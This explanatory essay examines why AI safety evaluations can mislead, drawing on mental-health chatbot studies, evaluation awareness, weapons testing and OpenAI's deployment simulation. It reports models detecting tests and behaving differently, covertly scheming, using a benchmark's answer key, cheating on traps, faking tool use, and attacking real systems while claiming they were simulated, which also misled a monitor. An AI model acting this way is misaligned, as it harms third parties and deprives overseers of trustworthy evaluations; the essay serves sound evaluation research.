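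A language model rereads the earlier conversation, or as much of it as fits, each time it replies. It picks up patterns from that text, which is how it learns a user's preferences without further training. If the earlier messages treat a delusion as true, the model may do so too. Nicholls and colleagues note that harmful conversations often run to hundreds or thousands of exchanges, while earlier studies with more than one exchange typically stopped after 8 to 20.

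In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm connected with chatbots, such as delusional thinking. They took 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long. For each user message, they gave a new model the text up to and including that message and had it write the next reply. They did not add these replies to the conversation, so every model received the same history. GPT-5.1 then judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

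When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 percent of the time with the short history and 41.1 percent of the time when the researchers added the 350 preceding messages. In an analysis that controlled for the chatbot's earlier behavior, another 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of replies that encouraged a personal attachment by about 6. The added messages had no clear effect on flattery or on helping users to do harm.

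Some of the rise may come from a change in the sample, because only long conversations could supply 350 earlier messages, and those may have been the more troubled ones. The judge also agreed only moderately with human raters, with an overall accuracy of 77.9 percent. This affects the rates themselves more than the comparison, unless the judge made different mistakes on long conversations.

The researchers also chose these conversations because they were harmful, so the rates are not failure rates for ordinary use. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same histories, 50 percent of its replies were delusional, compared with 86 percent in the original transcripts, most of which came from GPT-4o. A drop like this is expected after selecting the worst conversations. But Moore and colleagues add that the original product had memory and a system prompt, which their test lacked, so they may have underestimated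 the problem in some real chatbots.

Newer models generally did better, though not steadily. The share of delusional replies rose from 32 percent for GPT-4 Turbo to about 50 percent for GPT-4o, then fell to 16 percent for GPT-5.4. Across all models tested, it ranged from 11 percent for GPT-5.4 mini to 70 percent for a version of Grok 4.20.

Longer conversations can make some models riskier and others safer. Nicholls and colleagues wrote a conversation in which a researcher played "Lee", a depressed man who gradually becomes convinced that he lives in a simulation. They gave five models the same 12 test messages after none, 50 or all 116 turns of this conversation, and people rated the replies for risk from 0 to 3. GPT-4o's average rose from 0.77 to 1.50 and then 2.12. Gemini 3 Pro also became riskier. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant became safer, apparently because the longer history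 gave them more evidence that Lee was unwell.

A short test would have made GPT-4o look safer than it was and Claude look less safe. But the study used one invented conversation, with a single reply to each message, and Lee's condition was hard to miss by the end. Real users may give fewer clues. That could be why Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 became more delusional as conversations got longer, while the older GPT-5.2 Instant improved in this study.

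Chatbot safety depends on how the user behaves as well as how long the conversation lasts. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that some simulated mental health conversations stayed safe, some worsened gradually, some went wrong almost at once and some recovered. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. When the teenager pushed back on an answer, failures on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, unless the chatbot had instructions about dealing with teenagers. More than 80 percent of the chatbots showed the rise. Simulated patients predicted real ones badly in Bean and colleagues' trial, so the direction of these results is more trustworthy than their size.

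OpenAI has worked on the problem since its 2025 statement. It later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95 percent reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* reported that safe responses in long test conversations had improved by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others.

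The company gave no starting rates for the May figures. If "improved by 50 percent" means that safe responses became 1.5 times as common, they can't have made up more than 67 percent of responses before the update. The May test must then have been much harder than the one with the 95 percent result, or have used a stricter definition of safe. Both reports are evidence that the safeguards improved, but neither shows how often they still fail.

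Testers have practical reasons for keeping conversations short. Moore and colleagues limited their main test to about 20 messages because longer conversations cost much more to run and they could not reliably remove personal details from them. Because of this privacy problem, they have not released the longer conversations, so other researchers can't repeat that part of the study. Even *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which tests the chat apps people use as well as the API, stops at 20 turns.

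### Ranking models and catching regressions

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that it may be enough for a test to show which of two models is safer, or whether an update has made a model worse, even if it doesn't predict the failure rate in use. A clean range can likewise work well for comparing two guns. The developers Li and colleagues interviewed wanted benchmarks for similar purposes, to compare models and measure progress.

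This works when the missing conditions affect both guns alike. Suppose a second gun stops on 0.4 percent of clean rounds and 2 percent of muddy ones. On a clean range it stops twice as often as the gun in the earlier example, but when 40 percent of rounds are muddy, its stoppage rate is 1.04 percent, compared with 4.12 percent for the earlier gun.

In Nicholls and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's risk score with no earlier conversation was 0.77 and Grok 4.1 Fast's was 1.65, so a short test would have clearly favoured GPT-4o. After the full conversation, GPT-4o scored 2.12, above Grok's average of 1.91 for the whole study. In Bean and colleagues' trial, Command R+ was the worst of three models at naming medical conditions when given the full scenario, but it mentioned a relevant condition most often when talking to people. The differences between models in those conversations were small enough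 to be chance, but they don't support the original ranking.

Ranking models also requires enough prompts. Kaur calculates that if one model fails on 1 percent of prompts and another on 0.5 percent, testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is about 23 percent. Common failures are easier to compare until every model does so well that the scores no longer differ. Three of the five developers in Li and colleagues' study called this a common reason for abandoning a benchmark.

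Benchmarks are more reliable for detecting regressions, meaning things that worked before an update and fail after it. If a model used to refuse a dangerous request and now reliably answers it, the developer has found a real fault and can start fixing it without knowing how common the request is in real use.

A clean test result is weak evidence that nothing has got worse. OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update because none of them measured sycophancy.

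## Machines that behave differently when tested

A muddy gun jams as often on a firing range as in a trench, because it cannot detect that it is being tested. If testers left out the mud, they can add it and get a stoppage rate that holds at the front. This may not work for an AI model. If a model detects a test and behaves differently because of it, its failure rate on the same request can differ between testing and use. The measured rate would then still be wrong after testers added the missing conditions. The Chauchat did not have this problem, but some diesel cars have also behaved differently when tested.

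### Volkswagen's diesel cars

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers drove three diesel cars around California with measuring equipment on board. One car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another 5 to 20 times. Yet both cars had met the limit in a state laboratory, where a car runs through a set cycle of speeds on rollers. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two as Volkswagens.

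On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation to Volkswagen. The notice covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that software in the cars detected an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. According to the notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, which together matched the official test procedure.

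The road measurements alone could not have proved that Volkswagen's cars were detecting the test. Thompson and colleagues' third car met the limit on most routes but exceeded it about tenfold on hilly rural roads, and one of the Volkswagens met it on flat stretches of motorway under cruise control. Hills can raise emissions even in a car that cannot detect a test. A gap between test and road may come from different conditions, from detection of the test, or from both, so proving detection required evidence about the software.

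AI researchers have the same difficulty. Somebody wrote the rule that Volkswagen's software used to recognise the test, but a language model can learn what tests look like during training without anyone intending it, so researchers have no equivalent line of code to find.

### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is probably being tested. The term doesn't imply consciousness. In *The Evaluation Differential*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026) argue that what matters is whether signs of a test change a model's behaviour, whatever the mechanism.

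The simplest way to measure whether a model can tell tests from real use is to ask it. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers showed GPT-5.2 finished transcripts of its own work in a fresh session and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of traditional evaluation transcripts as tests, depending on the type of evaluation, but only 5.38 percent of production conversations. Private tests were as easy to spot as public ones, so the model was probably not just remembering published benchmarks.

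Its reasoning pointed to obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the production conversations it misclassified had similar features, because users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

In the worst case, this could make a test nearly useless. Suppose a model misbehaved only when it judged a situation to be real, and could tell tests from real use as well as GPT-5.2 did. It would judge at most 11 of 1,000 test transcripts to be real, compared with about 946 of 1,000 production conversations. If it misbehaved in a tenth of the cases it judged real, testers would see about one failure and users would see about 95.

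But GPT-5.2 was answering a direct question with the whole transcript in front of it. In an ordinary test, nobody asks the model whether it is being tested, and it has seen only what has happened so far. Researchers therefore also search its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, for mentions of a test. In alignment evaluations, which look for behaviour such as deception, GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in 1.2 percent of samples from one group of tests and 26.8 percent from another, compared with 0.018 percent in production.

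A broader measure, called metagaming, counts any reasoning about how somebody is overseeing or grading the work. GPT-5.2 reasoned this way in 62 to 76 percent of alignment samples and 0.12 percent of production conversations. Some of that reasoning may be harmless, since a model can reason about what a grader will reward without changing its behavior.

A model may also recognise a test without saying so in writing, so some researchers look at its internal activity. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found signs of recognition in about 26 percent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and 16 percent of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. These percentages can't be compared directly with GPT-5.2's, because the methods and tests differ, but in both cases the rates are much higher in tests than in use.

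Awareness of being tested also seems to be spreading. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. The lab Neo Research made the finding, and Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

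The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported another high figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). When it tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. Considering a possibility is weaker than concluding that it is true. The figure also has to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If Mythos 5.2 raised the same suspicion in 96 percent of real tasks, the suspicion would not show that it could tell tests from real use.

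### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test and still do exactly what it would have done otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic's written principles under which Claude may say that it suspects a test but should behave consistently either way. To learn whether a model does so, researchers have to change its awareness of being tested, keep the task the same, and see whether its behaviour changes.

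In a 2025 experiment that Vishwarupe and colleagues describe, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety lab, altered a model's reasoning about being tested. The model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed this reasoning and fewer when they inserted it. This is the best evidence that a good test result can overstate how well a model behaves outside tests, because the researchers changed the model's awareness themselves instead of comparing models that might differ in other ways.

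The experiment also makes it harder to judge how well training against scheming works. Scheming is when a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The training had reduced covert behaviour, but it had also made the models more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may have come from the models recognising that they were being tested.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Researchers damped internal features that had grown stronger during alignment training, many of which were associated with tests or fakery. With some of these features damped, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This fits the 2025 result, but the method is imprecise. One of the features represented "fake or suspicious content", and a model less alert to such content might misbehave more for reasons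 unrelated to tests.

A test of ability can also become unreliable when a model recognizes it. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out that it was probably taking BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, then found and used the answer key. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that the model did this with the skill the benchmark was meant to measure.

They propose a simple measure of the effect, which they call the Evaluation Differential:

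Evaluation Differential = rate of a behaviour in test-like contexts − rate in contexts like deployment

In one invented example, a model schemes in 5 percent of tests, and the safety rule allows up to 10 percent. Other evidence suggests that tests suppress scheming by 20 percentage points, so the differential (the rate in tests minus the rate in use) is −20. The rate in use is then 5 − (−20) = 25 percent, which is above the limit.

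Averaging more scores would not reveal that a model behaves differently in different contexts. If a test mixes two kinds of context equally, a model that always misbehaves in one and never in the other gets the same average score as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. Testers have to record the scores for each context separately and compare them.

A large difference in scores doesn't prove that the model recognised a test, because a change in conditions can be enough to cause it, as with the car on the hill. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a UK AISI study of flattery in which scores differed by 24 percentage points depending on whether the user's message was phrased as a question.

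### The model's guess about the purpose

The evidence so far suggests that awareness makes models look safer than they are, but OpenAI has since found the reverse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in long tasks where an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the safety evaluations than in comparable production situations.

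Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying that the task was an evaluation made no significant difference, but saying what the evaluation was for changed success rates substantially. The correct purpose and an incorrect one moved the rates in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps also stated a wrong purpose most often in their reasoning.

The comparison with production depends on how well the situations match, since harder cases in the tests could produce a gap by themselves. The wording experiment doesn't have that weakness, and it suggests that a model's guess about what a test is for affects its behavior more than whether it notices the test. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning it would have heeded in real work.

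A small experiment on newer models seems at first to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting shortcut and in some runs added the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent.

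But the added line announces a test and also mentions "agent behaviour", which hints at what the test is for. The drop is therefore compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's result. Fable 5.2 may simply be better than its predecessor at using that hint.

This was only one task, chosen because it had looked the most telling, and peralice calls the work very tentative, but the rest of the post gives some reason to take it seriously. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on peralice's full set of traps, against about 30 percent for Opus 5.5, the next best model. It also cheated on an ordinary coding benchmark with exploitable flaws, and peralice's impression is that it exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If that holds up, much of its good score on the traps came from recognising them.

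It would help if companies reported the size of this effect. cheema notes that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 does say how often test awareness seems to affect behavior. Investigators read the model's internal activity during audit conversations, and a judge scored how strongly test awareness was connected to something the model did. The connection was strong enough to count in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. But cheema complains that the report gives little indication of how much awareness changed the model's choices, or in which direction. Since the OpenAI results show effects in both directions, a reader can't assume that awareness made Mythos 5.2 look better in those 43 percent of transcripts.

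Current evidence supports the claim that awareness changes little, but only for some models and some kinds of awareness. Hsu and Arnesen's models behaved the same when simply told they were being tested, and peralice's line hardly changed Fable 5.1's behavior. These results are somewhat reassuring about those models, but it would be rash to assume the same of newer ones. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that awareness had already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, and a developer can only find out whether awareness affects its next model by testing for it.

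### Real systems taken for simulated ones

A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the exercises.

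In September Anthropic published a longer assessment. By then it had found a fourth incident and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding any others as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, which was that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic now thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

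The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the name matched and the model could reach it. An unreleased research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and decided it was a complete replica. The model stopped when it realised its mistake, but it carried on in most reruns from points in the same transcript. In the fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

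Claude Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. It published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, while repeatedly writing that everything was simulated. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the history of the task, and they were much more likely to judge that the systems were real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards interpretations that allowed it to continue.

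So the mistaken belief explains less than it first appeared to. A misconfigured exercise made the behavior possible, and the instructions gave Mythos 5 an excuse for it, but a more careful model would have stopped earlier. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed this. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

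UK AISI had a similar case with Mythos 5, except that AISI had allowed internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the behaviour was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

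These incidents again suggest that the purpose a model assumes matters more than whether it suspects a test. They undermine a suggestion by Ivanov, who designs alignment tests, that it would not be so bad if models always expected a test, because they would then behave the same way in tests and in use. That might work if they always expected a test of their honesty. But a model that thinks it is in a hacking exercise has been asked to attack things, and it is more dangerous if it wrongly believes that nothing is real.

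A model's belief that its environment is simulated can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tried new monitors that check a model's reasoning after the fact for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They would have caught the other incidents Anthropic studied closely but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Later tests are hard to interpret for the same reason. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. They might therefore refrain if the systems were real, but they might also behave well in the other 70 percent of runs partly because they suspect a safety test. XenoSpectrum's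 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or test awareness explains the newer models' improvement.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has written that it thinks the situation is simulated. This seems right, because a model that writes "this is only a simulation" and then attacks has shown that it will attack when it reaches that conclusion. Mythos 5 reached that conclusion wrongly on the real internet. The rate of such behaviour in a simulation may still be a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use, where few people ask for an attack.

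### Making tests harder to recognise

If obvious format cues reveal that a conversation is a test, testers can try removing them. The most direct way is to start from real conversations and have a new model write the next reply. When OpenAI did this with GPT-5.2, all three measures of test awareness came within a factor of 2.6 of their production rates. The model therefore classified at most about 14 percent of these conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100 percent for traditional evaluations. This is strong evidence that more realistic tests can make test awareness much less common, at least in chat.

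It is weaker evidence that the remaining awareness is harmless. Most real conversations give a model little opportunity to do anything terrible, so it would naturally seem unsuspicious in them. The cases that matter most for safety are rarer and stranger, and a model might be right to find them odd. In the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release*, one commenter noted that models begin to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, in real use as well as in replayed conversations. Ivanov reports building tests for scheming that models could not distinguish from production data. That would be harder to achieve, but the report comes from the designer of the method.

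*The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* makes the more basic objection that researchers cannot show a test is realistic before release, because they would need to compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in deployment. Asking the model whether the test looks real, or reading its reasoning, is only a substitute for that comparison, and researchers would have to check the substitute against deployment too. A sufficiently capable model that was trying to deceive its testers could also say that a test looked real when it had recognised it as a test.

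The objection is strongest for a model unlike any released before. For a modest update, a company can check its methods on the previous model, whose behaviour in use it has already seen, and assume that the new one is similar enough. Researchers caught Volkswagen out by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, and an AI company can similarly see how its models behave in use from its record of users' conversations. Outside testers usually don't have that record, though they have the most reason to doubt a company's good results.

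## Testing under conditions copied from deployment

Some guns work on a clean range but jam in the field, so armies have added dirt to engineering tests and given new weapons to ordinary soldiers to try before buying them in bulk. AI companies have only recently begun to do something comparable by testing new models on real conversations.

### Dust, sand and rain

In the winter of 1954 to 1955, the US Army tested two light machine guns of the same model at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland. The proving ground's report, *A Test of Gun, Machine, Light, Caliber .30, T161E2* (1955), describes the dust test in enough detail to repeat. The testers cleaned and lightly oiled each gun, loaded it with a 50-round belt and placed it in a box. They mixed nine pounds of one kind of sand with one pound of another and poured the mixture in at five pounds a minute, while somebody cranked a blower at 60 turns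 a minute. The gun spent one minute upright and one minute upside down. Then the testers took it out, wiped it, shook it, blew off what dust they could and tried to fire the 50 rounds.

They did this twice with each gun. The first time, they also opened the cover, took out the belt to clean it, and worked the bolt back and forth before firing. The second time, they left the belt where it was.

Both guns had already fired 2,000 rounds in clean conditions, one with no stoppages and the other with seven. The gun that had stopped seven times stopped six times in 50 rounds after the first dusting and 38 times after the second. The gun that had not stopped at all stopped at least 40 times in 50 rounds after each dusting.

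The gun that did better in the clean test therefore did worse in dust. Two guns and one run in each condition are too few to show how common such reversals are. But after 2,000 clean rounds, the testers had almost no warning of what would happen in the next 50.

Small details of a test can matter just as much. In the rain test, the gun with the perfect record fired 200 rounds without a stoppage after testers sprayed it while it lay level. They then sprayed it with the muzzle pointing up and with it pointing down, and it stopped 283 times in 400 rounds. Water left from the earlier soakings may have caused some of those stoppages, but testers who sprayed the gun only while it was level would have passed it.

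A dust box exposes every gun to the same dust, which is useful for comparing designs, but it does not copy any particular battlefield. Aberdeen's testers suggested first finding out how severe the dust would be where the army expected to use the gun, then modifying the gun to cope with it. They also noted that their dust test was milder than the standard one, in which the gun goes into the box loaded and with its bolt back, so that dust can reach the chamber. A gun could fail the standard test and still be good enough for most places, or pass it and then fail in a trench, where it stays in wet dirt for days.

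### Trials with troops

In 1923, France held the kind of troop trial it had planned for the Chauchat but never carried out. An expert committee and nine regiments tested six possible replacements, the regiments in field conditions, according to Forgotten Weapons' *French 1923 LMG Trials Report*.

The summary mentions no separate dirt test like Aberdeen's, but its results show that the guns were exposed to at least some dirt. The Vickers-Berthier malfunctioned easily when it was hot or slightly dirty, and in some tests up to 10 percent of its cartridges failed to feed properly. Testers liked the Browning but complained that its open bolt let in dirt. They preferred magazines to belts and strips, mainly because magazines protected the cartridges. It is unclear how much dirt the guns were exposed to, or whether each gun was exposed to the same amount.

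Most of those involved thought the Browning had won. The army instead adopted the Châtellerault, a French gun that was still in development during the trials and was tested late in the same year. Forgotten Weapons says this was the right choice, but not whether the nine regiments ever tried the gun.

U.S. law requires operational testing of major weapons. Congress created an independent testing office in the Pentagon in 1983, after the M16 malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called the Sergeant York failed tests. The office is known as DOT&E, after the title of its head, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Title 10 of the U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to establish whether "typical military users" can fight with the weapon.

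The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, as it stood in November 2026, bars a major weapon system from going beyond a small first production run until operational testing is complete. The Director must approve the test plan in writing and, after the test, report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The manufacturer's employees may not take part in the test, except in jobs they would also do in combat. An assessment based only on computer modelling or simulation does not count as operational testing.

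DOT&E's *Realistic Operational Conditions Guidance 3.0* adds that the weapons tested should be representative of those the factory will produce. Testing such weapons could have exposed the American Chauchat's short chambers, as long as the testers let the guns get hot.

Under a similar law, the 100 guns that France ordered in 1913 would have been the small first run, and the contract of October 1915 would have had to wait for the troop trials. The American law does allow a weapon to go into use before the final decision on full production, and the Director must then report as soon as practicable. The French army was desperate enough in 1915 that it might well have used that provision.

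The legal requirement still applies, but far fewer people now check that the Pentagon meets it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of DOT&E. The office's civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Warren opposes the cuts, but her letter takes both figures from an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress.

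GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Staff told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. The staff had an interest in the answer because the cuts were to their own office, but they were also the people best placed to know. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, reports that the army's new rifle is among the programmes the office no longer oversees. The army can still run its own tests of the rifle, but without the independent check that Congress introduced partly because of the M16.

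Weapons can also take a faster route to the troops. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 fast-track programmes. In December 2025 Congress amended the law to require that the office's budget be sufficient for its duties, according to the notes to the U.S. Code's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The Pentagon says the cuts will save money, according to Terrill's *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). By then the office had also taken its public reports off its website, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether testing has suffered.

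### Replaying real conversations

An AI company can use its users' past conversations to test a new model under conditions close to those of deployment. An army could not test a new gun this way, because it could not record every shot fired in a war and fire it again. OpenAI calls its version deployment simulation and describes it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

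Suppose somebody asked an existing model to plan a holiday, read the plan, and then asked what it would cost. The researchers pick that second question at random from recent traffic. They give the new model, which OpenAI has not yet released, the conversation up to and including that question, and it writes its own answer. Repeating this for hundreds of thousands of conversations gives a sample of what the new model would have said to real people.

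An automated audit then searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has seen before. One example is "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI discovered this without the simulation, but a later simulation of GPT-5.1's release showed that the audit would have found it.

For each kind of misbehaviour, old or new, the researchers write instructions for an AI grader and then stop changing them. Their forecast is the share of simulated answers that the grader marks as bad. If OpenAI releases the model, they run the same grader on real conversations and compare the two rates.

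Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but the grader may make the same mistakes both times. If it misses half of all lies before release, it will probably miss about half afterward too. The forecast could then be accurate about the grader's verdicts and still be wrong about how often the model lies.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviours for GPT-5.4. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

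The researchers publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. This timing protects the April forecasts against hindsight, but only the March forecasts came early enough to inform a release decision.

### How good the forecasts were

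The simplest use of a forecast is to learn whether a problem will get better or worse. The researchers compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI test, a set of hard prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. When a problem's rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the hard prompts.

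Those percentages represent 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts had produced no failures from any model and so could not indicate a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation got 9 of 10 right and the hard prompts got 7. The simulation still did better, but the sample is too small to show by how much.

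A company can't pick out those 13 cases before a release, because it doesn't yet know which rates will move by 1.5 times. Over all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures each error by dividing the larger of the forecast and the actual rate by the smaller, so a forecast of half or double the actual rate has an error of 2. It reports a median error of 1.5, but some errors were much larger. The table gives seven of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

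| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needlessly asking for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating invented facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

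The forecast for lying about tools was impressive, because the simulation predicted the rate to within 5 percent even though it tripled. The worst miss was calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as forecast. That is about 3,500 cases in ten million replies, when OpenAI would have expected about 170. Calculator hacking is a fairly mild form of dishonesty, but an error of that size would matter a great deal for a more dangerous behaviour.

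A forecaster with no simulation at all could simply assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. To compare the two methods, the researchers scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real result:

surprise = −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)]

Here *p* is the forecast rate, *N* is the number of real replies checked, and *K* is the number the grader marked as bad. A lower score is better, and on average the true rate gets the lowest score.

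The simulation scored better than assuming last time's rate on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. With a *p*-value of 0.66, the study provides no evidence that the simulation was an improvement. The result depends mostly on a few common behaviours. Leaving out invented facts would have given the simulation the better average, while leaving out lying about tools would have made its average much worse.

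OpenAI emphasises that the simulation predicted better than an assumption of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That is less impressive than it sounds, because assuming no change is bound to do badly on behaviours that changed. The simulation did better on only three of the nine behaviours whose rates stayed about the same. Still, a company mainly wants warning of large changes, and assuming last time's rate can never provide that. A forecaster could reasonably start from the old rates and use the simulation to warn of large changes, though calculator hacking shows that this warning can fail.

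The evidence that the simulation forecast rates better than hard prompts also weakened on closer inspection. In the April analysis, its advantage looked very unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.006). The researchers then found a mistake that had made the hard prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it raised *p* to 0.047. With the March forecasts, the only ones available before the release, *p* was 0.13. The researchers reported all of this, including a second correction that also counted against their method, which makes the rest of their figures easier to trust.

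### Where the errors came from

A forecast can go wrong because people talk to the new model differently from the old one, or because the test environment differs from the real product. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers could tell these two causes apart.

They first had GPT-5.4 answer messages taken from its own real conversations. These messages matched those in deployment exactly, so any difference from the rate in deployment had to come from the test environment. Next they compared these answers with GPT-5.4's answers to messages from older GPT-5.2 conversations. Both sets of answers came from the same test environment, so any difference between them came from the conversations.

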